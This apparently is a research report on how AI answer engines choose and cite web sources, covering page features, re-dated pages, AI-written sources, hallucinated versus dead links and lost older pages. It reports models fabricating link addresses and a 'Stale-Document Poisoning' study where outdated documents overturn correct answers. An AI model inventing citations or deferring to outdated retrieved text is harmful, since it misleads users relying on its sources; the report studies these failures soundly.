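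The home internet data had this problem. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites, but only 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter.

| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
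| Faster loading (per standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences within websites is statistically significant. In the software market, FAQ blocks were associated with 22.5% more citations in comparisons across websites and 1.9% fewer in comparisons within the same website.

Pages that closely matched users' questions had more citations. Among pages on the same website, those with titles one standard deviation closer in meaning to a question had 14.1% more citations, and those with a closer best-matching paragraph had 15.5% more. Pages that shared more words with the questions had 9.1% more. For ChatGPT alone, the title made no difference, probably because ChatGPT turns each question into its own searches. The best-matching paragraph was typically 45% of the way down the page, so an answer doesn't seem to need to be in a box at the top.

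Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website, while how often and how high a page appeared in ChatGPT's searches explained 32%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because ChatGPT cited only pages that its searches had returned, and a page's text also affects whether a search finds it. In the software market the figures were 10% and 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

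Little of the remaining variation was daily chance, since the pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited often on odd days were mostly the ones they cited often on even days. However, ChatGPT's citations within websites drifted over time. Two-week periods shared 40% of the variation when they were two weeks apart, but only 14% when they were ten weeks apart. If a site owner adds a summary box and sees more citations a month later, this drift could easily be the cause.

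The weak tendency for older pages to have fewer citations passed four of the five statistical checks in the home internet market but only one in the software market. The association between page age and citations was negative for ChatGPT and Gemini, but slightly positive and not significant for Perplexity.

These are associations, and two pages on one website can differ in ways Chen and Koudas did not measure, such as accuracy. The answers came from small models, and the questions were written for companies that use the researchers' monitoring platform. In the home internet market, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. Much of what ChatGPT cited was therefore the providers' own sales material, whether or not they used GEO.

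### New dates on old text

A site owner can also change the date on a page without changing the text. Archived snapshots can reveal this by showing what the page contained before the new date. Snapshot comparisons suggest that the practice is common among pages that rank well in Google, but they cover too few pages to give a reliable percentage.

Studies of updated pages usually can't separate real revisions from false ones. Seer Interactive found that 75% of the cited pages in its sample had been updated within the past year, more than half of them in the previous three months. It measured when each page was last updated, which does not show how much of the text changed.

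It is unclear whether a false date earns a page more citations. In controlled experiments, some language models made different choices when only an invented date was changed. In live answers, the association between newer dates and citations is much weaker. Chen and Koudas calculated a page's age from its publication or update date, so a false update date could have made a page count as new. Even if the association they found were entirely causal, making a page look one standard deviation newer would bring only about 5% more citations.

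Changing only the date on a page may not mislead Google, which also uses other signals to date pages. According to Ahrefs, John Mueller of Google has warned site owners against giving pages new dates without making matching changes to the content. A direct test would put new dates on a random half of a large set of similar pages and compare the two halves' citations.

False dates also distort research on the age of citations, so the low median ages of cited pages may partly reflect new dates on old text.

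### How many cited sources did AI write?

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026, *Synthetic Sources?*) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They used the products' ordinary websites, so they saw the same kind of answers as users do. The answers cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector, classed 3,056 of those, or 16%, as AI-written.

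The share of cited sources written by AI was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because each system's total includes sources that Allaham and Diakopoulos could not read. By the same measure, health had the highest share at 16.3%, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11%.

Detection errors could make the overall figure of 16% too high or too low. In a first test, Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. The researchers then tested it on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news, and Pangram did not flag 31% of them as AI-written. People may have written some of the unflagged articles, which would make the true error rate lower.

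The usual correction takes both kinds of error into account:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If Pangram detects 69% of AI-written texts and never flags human ones, the measured 16% implies a true share of about 23%. Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If it were that high and Pangram missed no AI-written text, the true share would be just under 15%. A reasonable range is therefore 15% to 23%, provided that Pangram performs about as well on other kinds of pages.

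Most of the AI-written sources came from websites the systems rarely cited. The 25 most-cited websites received 24% of all citations but supplied 3% of the AI-written sources. The study counted each source once, however often it appeared, so the AI-written share of the links users see could be different.

Allaham and Diakopoulos warn that AI-written text is not necessarily poor. Some of the flagged sources were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical research papers, where an author may have used AI to improve the English of a sound study. Another 28 came from a fact-checking website that describes itself as an AI-powered research tool and says it makes mistakes. The researchers did not check the accuracy of any of these pages. They found no notice about the use of AI on the 200 flagged pages they checked for one, so readers would have had no easy way to know whether AI had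 been used.

### How much of the web does AI write?

Whether 16% is high depends on how much AI-written text was available to cite, and estimates of that differ widely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 33% for English-only pages a month later, and 24% for all languages.

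Other studies looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages by the date the Wayback Machine first saved them. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran 55,400 English articles through three AI detectors, and Axios reported the results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

| Study | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
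|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, since early 2025 | About 50% (mainly AI-written) |

The second row is less certain than it looks because, according to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages in each crawl had a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample.

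The gap between 10% and 33% is surprising because both studies used Common Crawl and the same free version of Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected for detection errors and Bestvater and colleagues did not, but this may explain little of the gap. If the detector missed 28% of AI texts, as it did in some benchmark tests, and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the correction would raise 10% only to about 13%.

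Other choices must explain most of the gap. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and excluded pages where it was shorter than 500 characters, while Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which usually include menus and other repeated material. The two teams also used different thresholds for classifying text as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues' settings flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in the other study. They subtracted these false alarms, but the correction is large enough that their estimate depends heavily on its accuracy.

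Both studies found far less AI text on government and university websites. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 5.8% for .gov addresses, 6.1% for .edu and 29.5% for .com. The share was also lower on the websites that other important sites link to most (11.6%) than on the least connected ones (27.5%).

Growth in new AI-written articles has slowed, according to Graphite, but Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages was rising faster than before, by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Both could be true, because if AI keeps writing half of all new articles, its share of the whole web will still rise toward half as new pages accumulate and older ones disappear. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites an earlier forecast by Europol, the EU's police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, which is far above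 the current level.

### Do AI systems favor AI-written pages?

The 16% AI-written share of cited sources is above the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found for all English pages but well below their 35% for recent ones. The comparison with recent pages may be fairer because AI answers often cite them, and it suggests that AI-written pages are cited less than their number would predict. An earlier analysis by Graphite found a similar gap, with AI writing about half of new articles but only 18% of those that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*.

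That gap doesn't show that AI systems avoid AI writing. In Allaham and Diakopoulos' study, government websites received a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites, and AI text is rare on government websites. A system that favors government pages will cite little AI text even if it doesn't take authorship into account. However, reputable news publishers often block AI crawlers, which may increase the share of citations that go to AI-written pages.

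A preference could also arise earlier, when a search system compares a question with millions of passages. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, a paper cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), states in its title that search systems based on neural networks favor text written by language models. To test this fairly, researchers need pairs of passages with the same meaning, one written by a person and one by a language model. Finding the preference in a research system would not prove that ChatGPT or Gemini has it, since their search systems are private and combine many signals.

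The GEO experiments offer a hint about the later step, when a model writes the answer. GPT-3.5 gave a page 28% more weight after rewriting it in smoother language, but less weight after rewriting it to include extra words from the question. The model might have favored text like its own, but the type of rewrite mattered more than the fact that a model had done it.

### When AI text feeds back into AI

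AI-written pages can return to AI systems through search or training. Suppose a language model writes an article in 2026 that gives a town's population from 2015. An AI system cites the article in an answer, and a user publishes a second article based on that answer. The next search finds two pages that agree, although both depend on the same old figure. Both pages have new dates, so the figure looks current.

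AI writes a large share of new web pages. AI answers cite some of these pages, and the crawls that developers use for training contain many more. Researchers have measured several parts of this loop, but nobody has yet shown how often an error passes from an AI answer to a new page and then into another AI answer.

The effect of AI text on accuracy is also uncertain. Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples of new web pages from 2022 to 2025 and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements. With only 33 samples, they could have missed a modest effect. They also found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages. Ten AI-written pages may therefore add less independent evidence than ten pages by different people.

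For training, the main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output get worse with each generation. Dolezal and colleagues write that the growth of AI text has turned this theoretical risk into a practical concern. They add that it is unclear whether collapse happens only when a model learns from its own predecessors, or also when the text comes from many different models. Language models have kept improving while AI text in Common Crawl has grown, so any harm so far has been too small to cancel out other advances.

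Developers can reduce the risk from AI text in training data by filtering new crawls or giving more weight to old ones. Visokay and colleagues treat crawls from before 2022 as almost free of AI text and use them to measure how often their detectors mistake human writing for AI text. Old crawls are useful in training for the same reason, although they contain nothing about later events.

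## Do the links in AI answers lead to real pages?

A link in an AI answer can fail because the page has gone offline or because the model made up the address, which is called a hallucinated link. Readers may still find an archived copy of a page that has gone offline, but there is no copy to find if the address was made up.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to separate the two on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, using two sets of questions. DRBench has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and its creators had already collected answers from many AI systems. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields, and Rao and colleagues put these questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

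The paper reports that 53,090 links were checked for DRBench and 168,021 for ExpertQA. The ten systems in its DRBench results account for only 23,269 links, so the DRBench total probably includes links from 13 systems that were left out of the analysis.

### How the study classified failed links

1. A program requests the address. If the server returns the success code, the link counts as working.
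2. If the server refuses access with the code 403, the link does not count as a failure, because many sites refuse all automated visitors.
3. Any other error code, a failed connection or a timeout makes the link "non-resolving".
4. The program looks up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine. If it finds a snapshot from any date, the link is "stale", meaning that a real page has gone offline. If it finds none, the link is "hallucinated".

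| System (DRBench) | Links | Stale | Hallucinated | All non-resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 0.8% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 0% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
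| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 0% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% | 18.5% |

These systems are now old. OpenAI shut down the two GPT-4o search models in July 2026, according to its developer guide, *Web search*. Newer products may do much better. In Chen and Koudas' study, every address that a small ChatGPT model cited came from its own searches, so the model invented none of them.

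### Deep research agents

Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per task and OpenAI's gave 41, compared with 3 to 24 for the ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues classed 10.7% of the two agents' links as hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems.

That difference comes entirely from Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of the four other OpenAI models, while Gemini's agent had almost three times the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may create new addresses by blending patterns from those it has seen, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened. They could not check either idea without access to the companies' systems.

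### Failed links by academic field

In the ExpertQA test, 8.2% of links failed. The rate was 9.4% for Claude, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini.

| Field | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5.1 | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| History | 3.9% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 5.3% | 17.4% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| Classical studies | 7.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
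| Theology | 10.2% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Rao and colleagues do not divide these failures into stale and hallucinated links, and many of the links may never have appeared in an answer. For GPT-5.1, they used a list that OpenAI describes as every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. For Claude, they used the results that the search tool returned. A model cannot have invented an address that a search tool gave it, so most of these failures are probably dead pages or server problems. The differences between fields may therefore reflect how many dead pages remain in the search indexes, with more in theology and classics than in business.

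### When a real page looks invented

A real page that went offline before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated. In the Internet Archive's check of Pew's data, 10 of every 26 dead pages had no archived copy.

This ratio gives a rough correction. If 16 dead pages have snapshots for every 10 that don't, the share of links to real but unarchived pages is about 10/16 of the stale share. For Gemini's agent, that is 5.2% × 10/16, or about 3.3%. Subtracting this from 13.3% leaves about 10%.

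The table repeats the calculation with two other results from the same check. In Pew's general sample, 14 of every 27 dead pages had no snapshot, compared with about 2 of 40 among links from the *New York Times*.

| System | Hallucinated, as reported | Corrected with *Times* links | Corrected with all Pew links | Corrected with Pew's general sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
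| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

If archives cover AI-cited pages no better than they cover the pages in Pew's sample, Claude and OpenAI's agent may not have invented any links. Missing snapshots cannot explain most of the Gemini agent's links classed as hallucinated under any of these assumptions.

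Pages cited by AI are probably better archived than the pages Pew studied, because search engines and archive crawlers both tend to find pages that many other sites link to. That would make the *Times* column the closest match, although its sample came from pages already in the archive. But AI systems also cite many pages that are only months old, which an archive may not have reached yet, and hundreds of news sites now restrict the Internet Archive. Researchers could narrow the range by checking how many of the working links in the same answers have snapshots.

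The correction changes nothing for the four GPT models in the table, because none of their roughly 110 failed links had a snapshot. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models fabricated all of them. Another possible cause is the tags that OpenAI adds to links so that publishers can count visitors. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ* describes these tags for ChatGPT, and sample output from GPT-4o's search model in a developer forum thread, *Gpt-4o-search-preview gives unrelated data when using structured outputs*, has one at the end of every link.

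NYU's *On a website, parameters added to a URL should reflect the data* explains that archiving tools treat these additions as part of the address, so a search for the tagged address could miss a snapshot of the same page saved without the tag. Rao and colleagues do not mention removing tags, and nobody seems to have tested whether the tags affected the result. Such a mismatch would explain the missing snapshots but not why the links failed.

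### Could the true rate be higher?

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds but acknowledge that missing snapshots inflate them. Some errors do lower the rates. An invented address passes as a working link if the site returns the success code for pages that don't exist, as 13.1% of sites did in Zhang's test.

Refusals can also hide invented links. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of refused pages in a full browser and classed 99.7% of them as not dead. But 84% showed only a paywall, a block on automated visitors or a similar notice. Such a notice shows that the site is running, but it might also appear for an invented address.

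Other errors push the rate up. The program counted "too many requests" responses as failures, except those from Reddit, though almost all such pages worked in the browser test. The Wayback Machine's lookup service gives the same empty reply for a page it never saved and one it cannot currently show, according to *Wayback Machine*. Some pages may also have gone offline after a system cited them but before the researchers checked them.

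Extracting links from text can also cause errors. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. The first audit had read the citations from PDF files, where missing spaces joined valid identifiers to the text that followed. When İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files, only 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, appeared to be fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations the first audit had flagged.

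Rao and colleagues also extracted the DRBench links from running text by pattern matching. This may have worked well, but they do not report checking a sample by hand.

The surest way to tell whether a model invented a link is to check the system's search log for the address, but users of chat products usually can't see this log. In *Outdated link citations with responses api and search tool*, a developer describes asking GPT-4.1 for help pages about a payment app. The model returned an address with a plausible title and a wrong article number, and the developer could not tell whether the address was outdated or invented.

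### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, a small program that a model can use while it writes. It returns one of four results, according to PyPI's *urlhealth* page.

| Server's response | Snapshot in the Wayback Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success (200) | Not checked | Live |
| Page not found (404) | Yes | Dead, with the snapshot's address |
| Page not found (404) | No | Likely hallucinated |
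| Anything else, or no connection | Not checked | Unknown |

The researchers gave three models 435 of the ExpertQA questions and let them check and correct their links over several rounds.

| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Improvement | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4 times | 20.2% |

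The improvement is probably real, but "under 1%" is too low. The detailed results for GPT-5.1 list 0.6% of links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, or 2.4% in total. These percentages may include links that the model proposed and later removed.

In a browser check of 600 unknown links from before the correction, 11% were dead. If the same share applies after the correction, unknown links add one to two percentage points to each model's failure rate.

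The "before" figures may also cover different links from the "after" figures. If they come from the earlier ExpertQA test, they cover pages that the search tools returned, while the "after" figures cover links that the models proposed. GPT-5.1 had 46 links per question in the earlier test and 11 in this one.

A model also has to act on the results. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed. In some cases, 14 rounds of correction did not remove them.

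### What happens to the older source?

Suppose a model cites a city's 2011 report on flood defences, and the program finds that the page is dead but archived. The model could cite the snapshot, look for another page with the same figure, or leave the figure out. All three would remove the failed link and count as a success in this test. Rao and colleagues do not report how often the models did each.

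The choice of how to handle a dead link matters a great deal for older evidence. An archived snapshot keeps the original source in the answer. A replacement found through search is likely to be newer, because the search covers pages that are still online. It may also only repeat the old report secondhand. If the model drops the figure, the reader will not know it was ever available.

If a dead page has no snapshot, the program labels it "likely hallucinated", which gives the model a good reason to discard a source that was real. But when the whole site has gone, the connection fails and the program returns "unknown" without checking for a snapshot. In Pew's sample, 9 of every 25 pages that had disappeared were on sites that had gone entirely.

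A better test would record how the model handled each failed link, along with the dates of the old and new sources. Developers could instruct the model to prefer a snapshot when one exists and to note in the answer any source it has to drop.

### A working link may not support the claim

Link checkers test whether an address works, not what the page contains. According to Rao and colleagues, DRBench's creators found that the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's deep research and 94% of those from Claude with search. If the 78% applies only to links that open, and 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research don't open, then about 70% of its citations both open and support the claim.

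Even a page that supports a statement may not be where the model got the information. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were added to statements the model had already produced from memory. Readers can still use such a citation to check the statement, but they learn little from it about which sources shaped the answer.

### Saving a copy with each citation

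A retrieval system has the text of a page when it writes an answer, so it could save a dated copy and link to it alongside the original. This would protect the reader from link rot and content drift. Finding a snapshot later is less reliable, because the urlhealth program does not request a copy from a particular date and may return one that differs from the text the model used.

The PyPI page for *linkmend* describes a program for website owners that can archive a page before it goes offline and replace dead links with archived copies. The owner of Gwern.net checks for broken links every month and explains in *Archiving URLs* that finding one early leaves time to recover the page from archives or search engine caches, although the checker raises many false alarms.

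AI answers can link to so many pages that saving copies of them all is difficult. Gemini's agent gives 113 links per report, so archiving the pages for 100 reports would require more than 11,000 copies. The Wayback Machine limits automated requests and cannot save pages from publishers that block it. An AI company could keep the copies itself, but copyright may prevent it from showing them to readers, and outsiders would have to trust that it had not altered them. Saving only the passage behind each claim would take less space and might raise fewer objections from publishers, but readers would lose the surrounding text.

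FutureSearch's *A Guide For LLM-Assisted Web Research* describes a benchmark in which AI agents search frozen snapshots of the internet. Because the pages stay the same, researchers can later check an answer against the text available to the agent.

### Permanent identifiers

Another approach is to cite a permanent identifier instead of a web address. The best known is the DOI (digital object identifier), which publishers register mainly for scholarly works. A central service redirects readers to the document's current location. If a journal moves its website, the publisher can update the record so that old citations still work.

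A DOI does not preserve the text it points to, and it works only while the publisher keeps its record current. Few company pages, forum posts or local news articles have a DOI. If a page changes often, the identifier must also point to a particular version, as a link to an old revision of a Wikipedia article does.

An identifier that works can also lead to the wrong document. Among the references that İlter checked automatically, 30 listed a real work with another work's identifier. Two of the fabricated references had the correct identifier of a real paper but listed invented or extra authors and a changed title. A program that tested only whether the identifier worked would have approved all 32.

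Comparing titles and authors catches only some of these errors. Nine of the 13 fabricated references mixed details from real publications, and İlter's automatic author comparison flagged only two of them. İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

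## What is lost when older pages drop out of the evidence?

The argument that these losses make AI answers worse has four premises:

1. Older pages leave the evidence base faster than newer ones.
2. The losses are not random.
3. Some questions need the lost pages.
4. Newer pages do not replace them.

If all four conditions hold for a question, an AI system will probably answer it wrongly, incompletely or not at all. If any one of them doesn't hold, losing the older pages may do no harm.

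In Pew's sample, older pages were more likely to have disappeared: 38% of those from 2013 were no longer available, compared with 8% of those from 2023. Some of the lost text survives in old crawls.

### Why the pattern of losses matters

If pages disappeared at random, most well-documented facts would survive. Suppose each page has a 38% chance of disappearing, independently of the others. A fact that appears on only one page then has a 38% chance of being lost, a fact on two pages has a 14% chance (0.38²), and a fact on five pages has a chance of less than 1% (0.38⁵).

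The calculation fails when one decision removes all five pages. An agency can delete everything it has published on a topic, and a newspaper chain can use one rule to block crawlers from dozens of its local papers. Archives may be missing the same pages. *Quantifying Global Foreign Affairs with a Multimodal Dataset of Diplomatic Websites*, which collected news from the sites of foreign ministries and heads of government, reports that most of these sites delete older posts or lose them during updates. For most of the sites, the Wayback Machine had saved only the landing pages.

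### Lost pages that had little value or only moved

Many of the pages that disappear are expired job advertisements, old product listings, spam or copies of other pages. The FineWeb experiment suggested that text found only in an old crawl is often of poor quality. The number of dead pages therefore overstates how much useful evidence has been lost.

Few of the older pages that drop out of the evidence are valuable, so page counts alone can't show how much is lost. But the loss still matters to someone whose question depends on one of those few. A planning notice from 2009 has few readers and few incoming links, yet it may be the only online record of who objected to a building.

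Other pages have only changed address. In *Evaluating Methods to Rediscover Missing Web Pages from the Web Infrastructure*, Klein and Nelson (2010) argue that information on the web is "rarely completely lost, it is just missing". They cite a 2000 study by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that 23% to 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers no longer worked, depending on the year. After a partly manual search, only 3% were still inaccessible.

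Klein and Nelson tested automatic ways to find pages whose addresses no longer work. They took 309 working pages, treated their addresses as broken, and searched for each page by its title or its most distinctive words. Searching by title first and then by keywords put more than 75% of the pages at the top of the results. Every page in the test was still online, so the result shows how easily a search engine can find an existing page, but not how many missing pages still exist.

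The share of pages that have moved varies greatly between samples. Far more of the archived sites that Meehan checked had disappeared than had moved. Authors often post research papers in several places, which may be why Lawrence and colleagues recovered so many. For an AI system that searches by content, a page that has moved is hardly a loss if the search engine has indexed the new address.

### When newer pages fill the gap

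A later account can be better than an early one. The first reports of an accident often get the number of deaths wrong, and an article written a year later can use the official investigation. If the later article also describes the early mistakes, most readers will not need the original reports.

Newer pages can also replace older ones on a large scale. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, took 203 programming questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building software with language models, and broke the answers into 640 key facts. They searched snapshots of ten collections of code and documentation from October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's main collection shrank by 67% in that year, from 11,037 documents to 3,628. Even so, a language model judged that 639 of the 640 facts each had support in at least one document from the 2025 snapshots.

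Much of the supporting evidence had shifted to other projects. The share of supporting documents from LangChain's main collection fell from 51% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. For one question, the number of supporting documents rose from 12 to 26 as competing projects documented similar functions.

This is good evidence that a source can shrink without leaving a gap, at least for software people still use. The software's developers and their competitors have a reason to keep explaining how it works. Nobody has a similar reason to rewrite a planning notice from 2009. The test also covered only one year, and programmers usually want code that works now, so it did not examine what the documentation used to advise.

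### When old pages cause errors

For time-sensitive queries, losing an old page can improve the answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform rules had changed. They first asked models each question without documents, and when a model answered correctly, they asked again with a document that had once been right.

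The outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Instructing the models to follow the document raised those figures to 66% and 75%. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, made the same error in a separate test, where one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so a search system that had lost the old pages would have done much better.

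An outdated document can still be the right source for a question about the past. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, and the guidance has since changed. The old guidance could harm a patient who asks what to take today, but it is the best evidence of why a doctor prescribed the drug in 2010.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this difference on 50 changes by keeping the old document and moving only the date of the question. Dates alone had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Labelling old pages with the period when they applied could therefore prevent many of these errors without removing the pages.

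### Questions that still need older pages

Four kinds of question survive these objections. The examples are invented.

| Kind of question | Example | Why a newer page may fail |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew or advised at a given date | What did a hospital tell patients about a drug in 2012? | It gives current advice, or describes the past with hindsight |
| How a claim changed | Has a carmaker lowered its stated battery range since launch? | It shows only the latest version |
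| Who said something first | Who first reported a fault in a brake design? | It repeats the claim without its origin |
| A local event with one report | Why did a town close its library in 2009? | It does not exist |

If someone has written a good history, it can answer the first three kinds of question. But the historian needed the older pages to write it, and readers need them to check it.

Questions about who did something first are especially vulnerable to lost pages, because if the earliest report disappears, the second earliest looks like the first. An AI system would then find a real page with a correct date but name the wrong person, and nothing in its sources would reveal the error.

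A question about change over time may need many versions of one page. *National and state-level datasets of United States forensic DNA databases 2001-2025* (2025) used Wayback Machine snapshots to rebuild the FBI's published statistics on its national DNA database from July 2001 to August 2025. Before 2007, the FBI had a separate page for each state or other jurisdiction, so the researchers searched more than 50 addresses for those years alone. They had to date the early pages by time of capture because the pages themselves carried no dates. An AI system that saw only the live page could not have reconstructed the series from it.

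### US government pages in 2025

In January 2025, President Trump's new administration ordered agencies to remove material on diversity programs and "gender ideology". By February 2, more than 8,000 pages had disappeared from over a dozen government websites, according to The New York Times' *Thousands of U.S. Government Web Pages Have Been Taken Down* (2025). The newspaper had downloaded the sites' own page lists on a Friday and compared them with new lists that night and the next day. FlowingData's *About 8,000 U.S. government pages taken down* (2025) lists the largest losses as about 3,000 pages each from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Census Bureau, and 1,000 from the Office of Justice Programs.

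The lists contained more than 7 million pages, and only about 0.1% of them went missing in those first days. The losses followed orders about particular subjects and affected information on vaccines, veterans' care and hate crimes, so they matter more than a random loss of the same size would.

Later counts are higher. Six weeks into the administration, the Internet Archive had cataloged about 73,000 removed pages, Mark Graham said in Michigan Public's *As the Trump administration purges web pages* (2025). The two figures cover different periods and use different methods. The Archive could also count only the removed pages it knew about, so its total doesn't show how many it missed. A year later, Graham said in Axios' *Inside the Internet Archive's race to save federal webpages* (2026) that the removals and changes were far larger than any earlier ones on the web.

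New administrations usually change federal websites, so 2017 is a useful comparison for 2025. Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025) reports that the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI), which monitors environmental pages, counted 371 important changes in the first 100 days of Trump's first term and 632 in the same period of 2025. EDGI was watching more than 25,000 pages in 2017 but only 4,429 in 2025, so the rate rose from at most 1.5 changes per 100 pages to about 14. The real difference may be smaller if EDGI, with fewer volunteers in 2025, concentrated on the pages it expected to change.

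Since 2004, libraries and research groups have copied US government websites around the end of each presidential term. Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025) reports that they had collected more than 100 million unique pages when the latest crawl was two-thirds complete. In March 2025, the Internet Archive had the only public copy of a congressional committee's interactive timeline of the January 6 attack on the Capitol. But its Wayback Machine apparently did not capture a CDC report on the risks of bird flu to people and pets, which was online only briefly.

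A copy is also of limited use if nobody can find it by subject. *GovScape* (2025) describes a search system for 10 million PDF files from the 2020 crawl. An AI system that uses an ordinary web search would not benefit from such a collection unless its developers connected the two.

Some pages change without disappearing. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, compared descriptions of federal health datasets with archived copies. They found substantial changes in 114 of 232 datasets, and in 106 of these the agencies had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 included a record of the change, according to *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025).

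In one case, the Department of Veterans Affairs renamed a column in data about health care use in 2021. If the original survey had asked about gender, an AI system that read the new label would describe the data incorrectly, and the page would still look official. Some changes may have helped, because they made the descriptions more consistent in a quarter of the altered datasets. Freilich and Kesselheim compared only words, so they could not have found altered numbers. *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, from The Journalist's Resource, notes that many datasets had no archived copy to compare. The 49% may therefore not apply to federal data in general.

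Doctors for America, a physicians' group, and San Francisco sued over the health pages. A court held that 11 agencies had acted unlawfully and ordered them to restore hundreds of pages, according to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs. By July 2025, the government had reported restoring 67 of the 212 pages on the plaintiffs' list, and some pages were still missing or incomplete (Danford, 2025, *Judge orders restoration of deleted federal health data*). In September, the agencies were still working out which pages they had changed and why (Office of Personnel Management, 2025, *Defendants' Tenth Compliance Report*).

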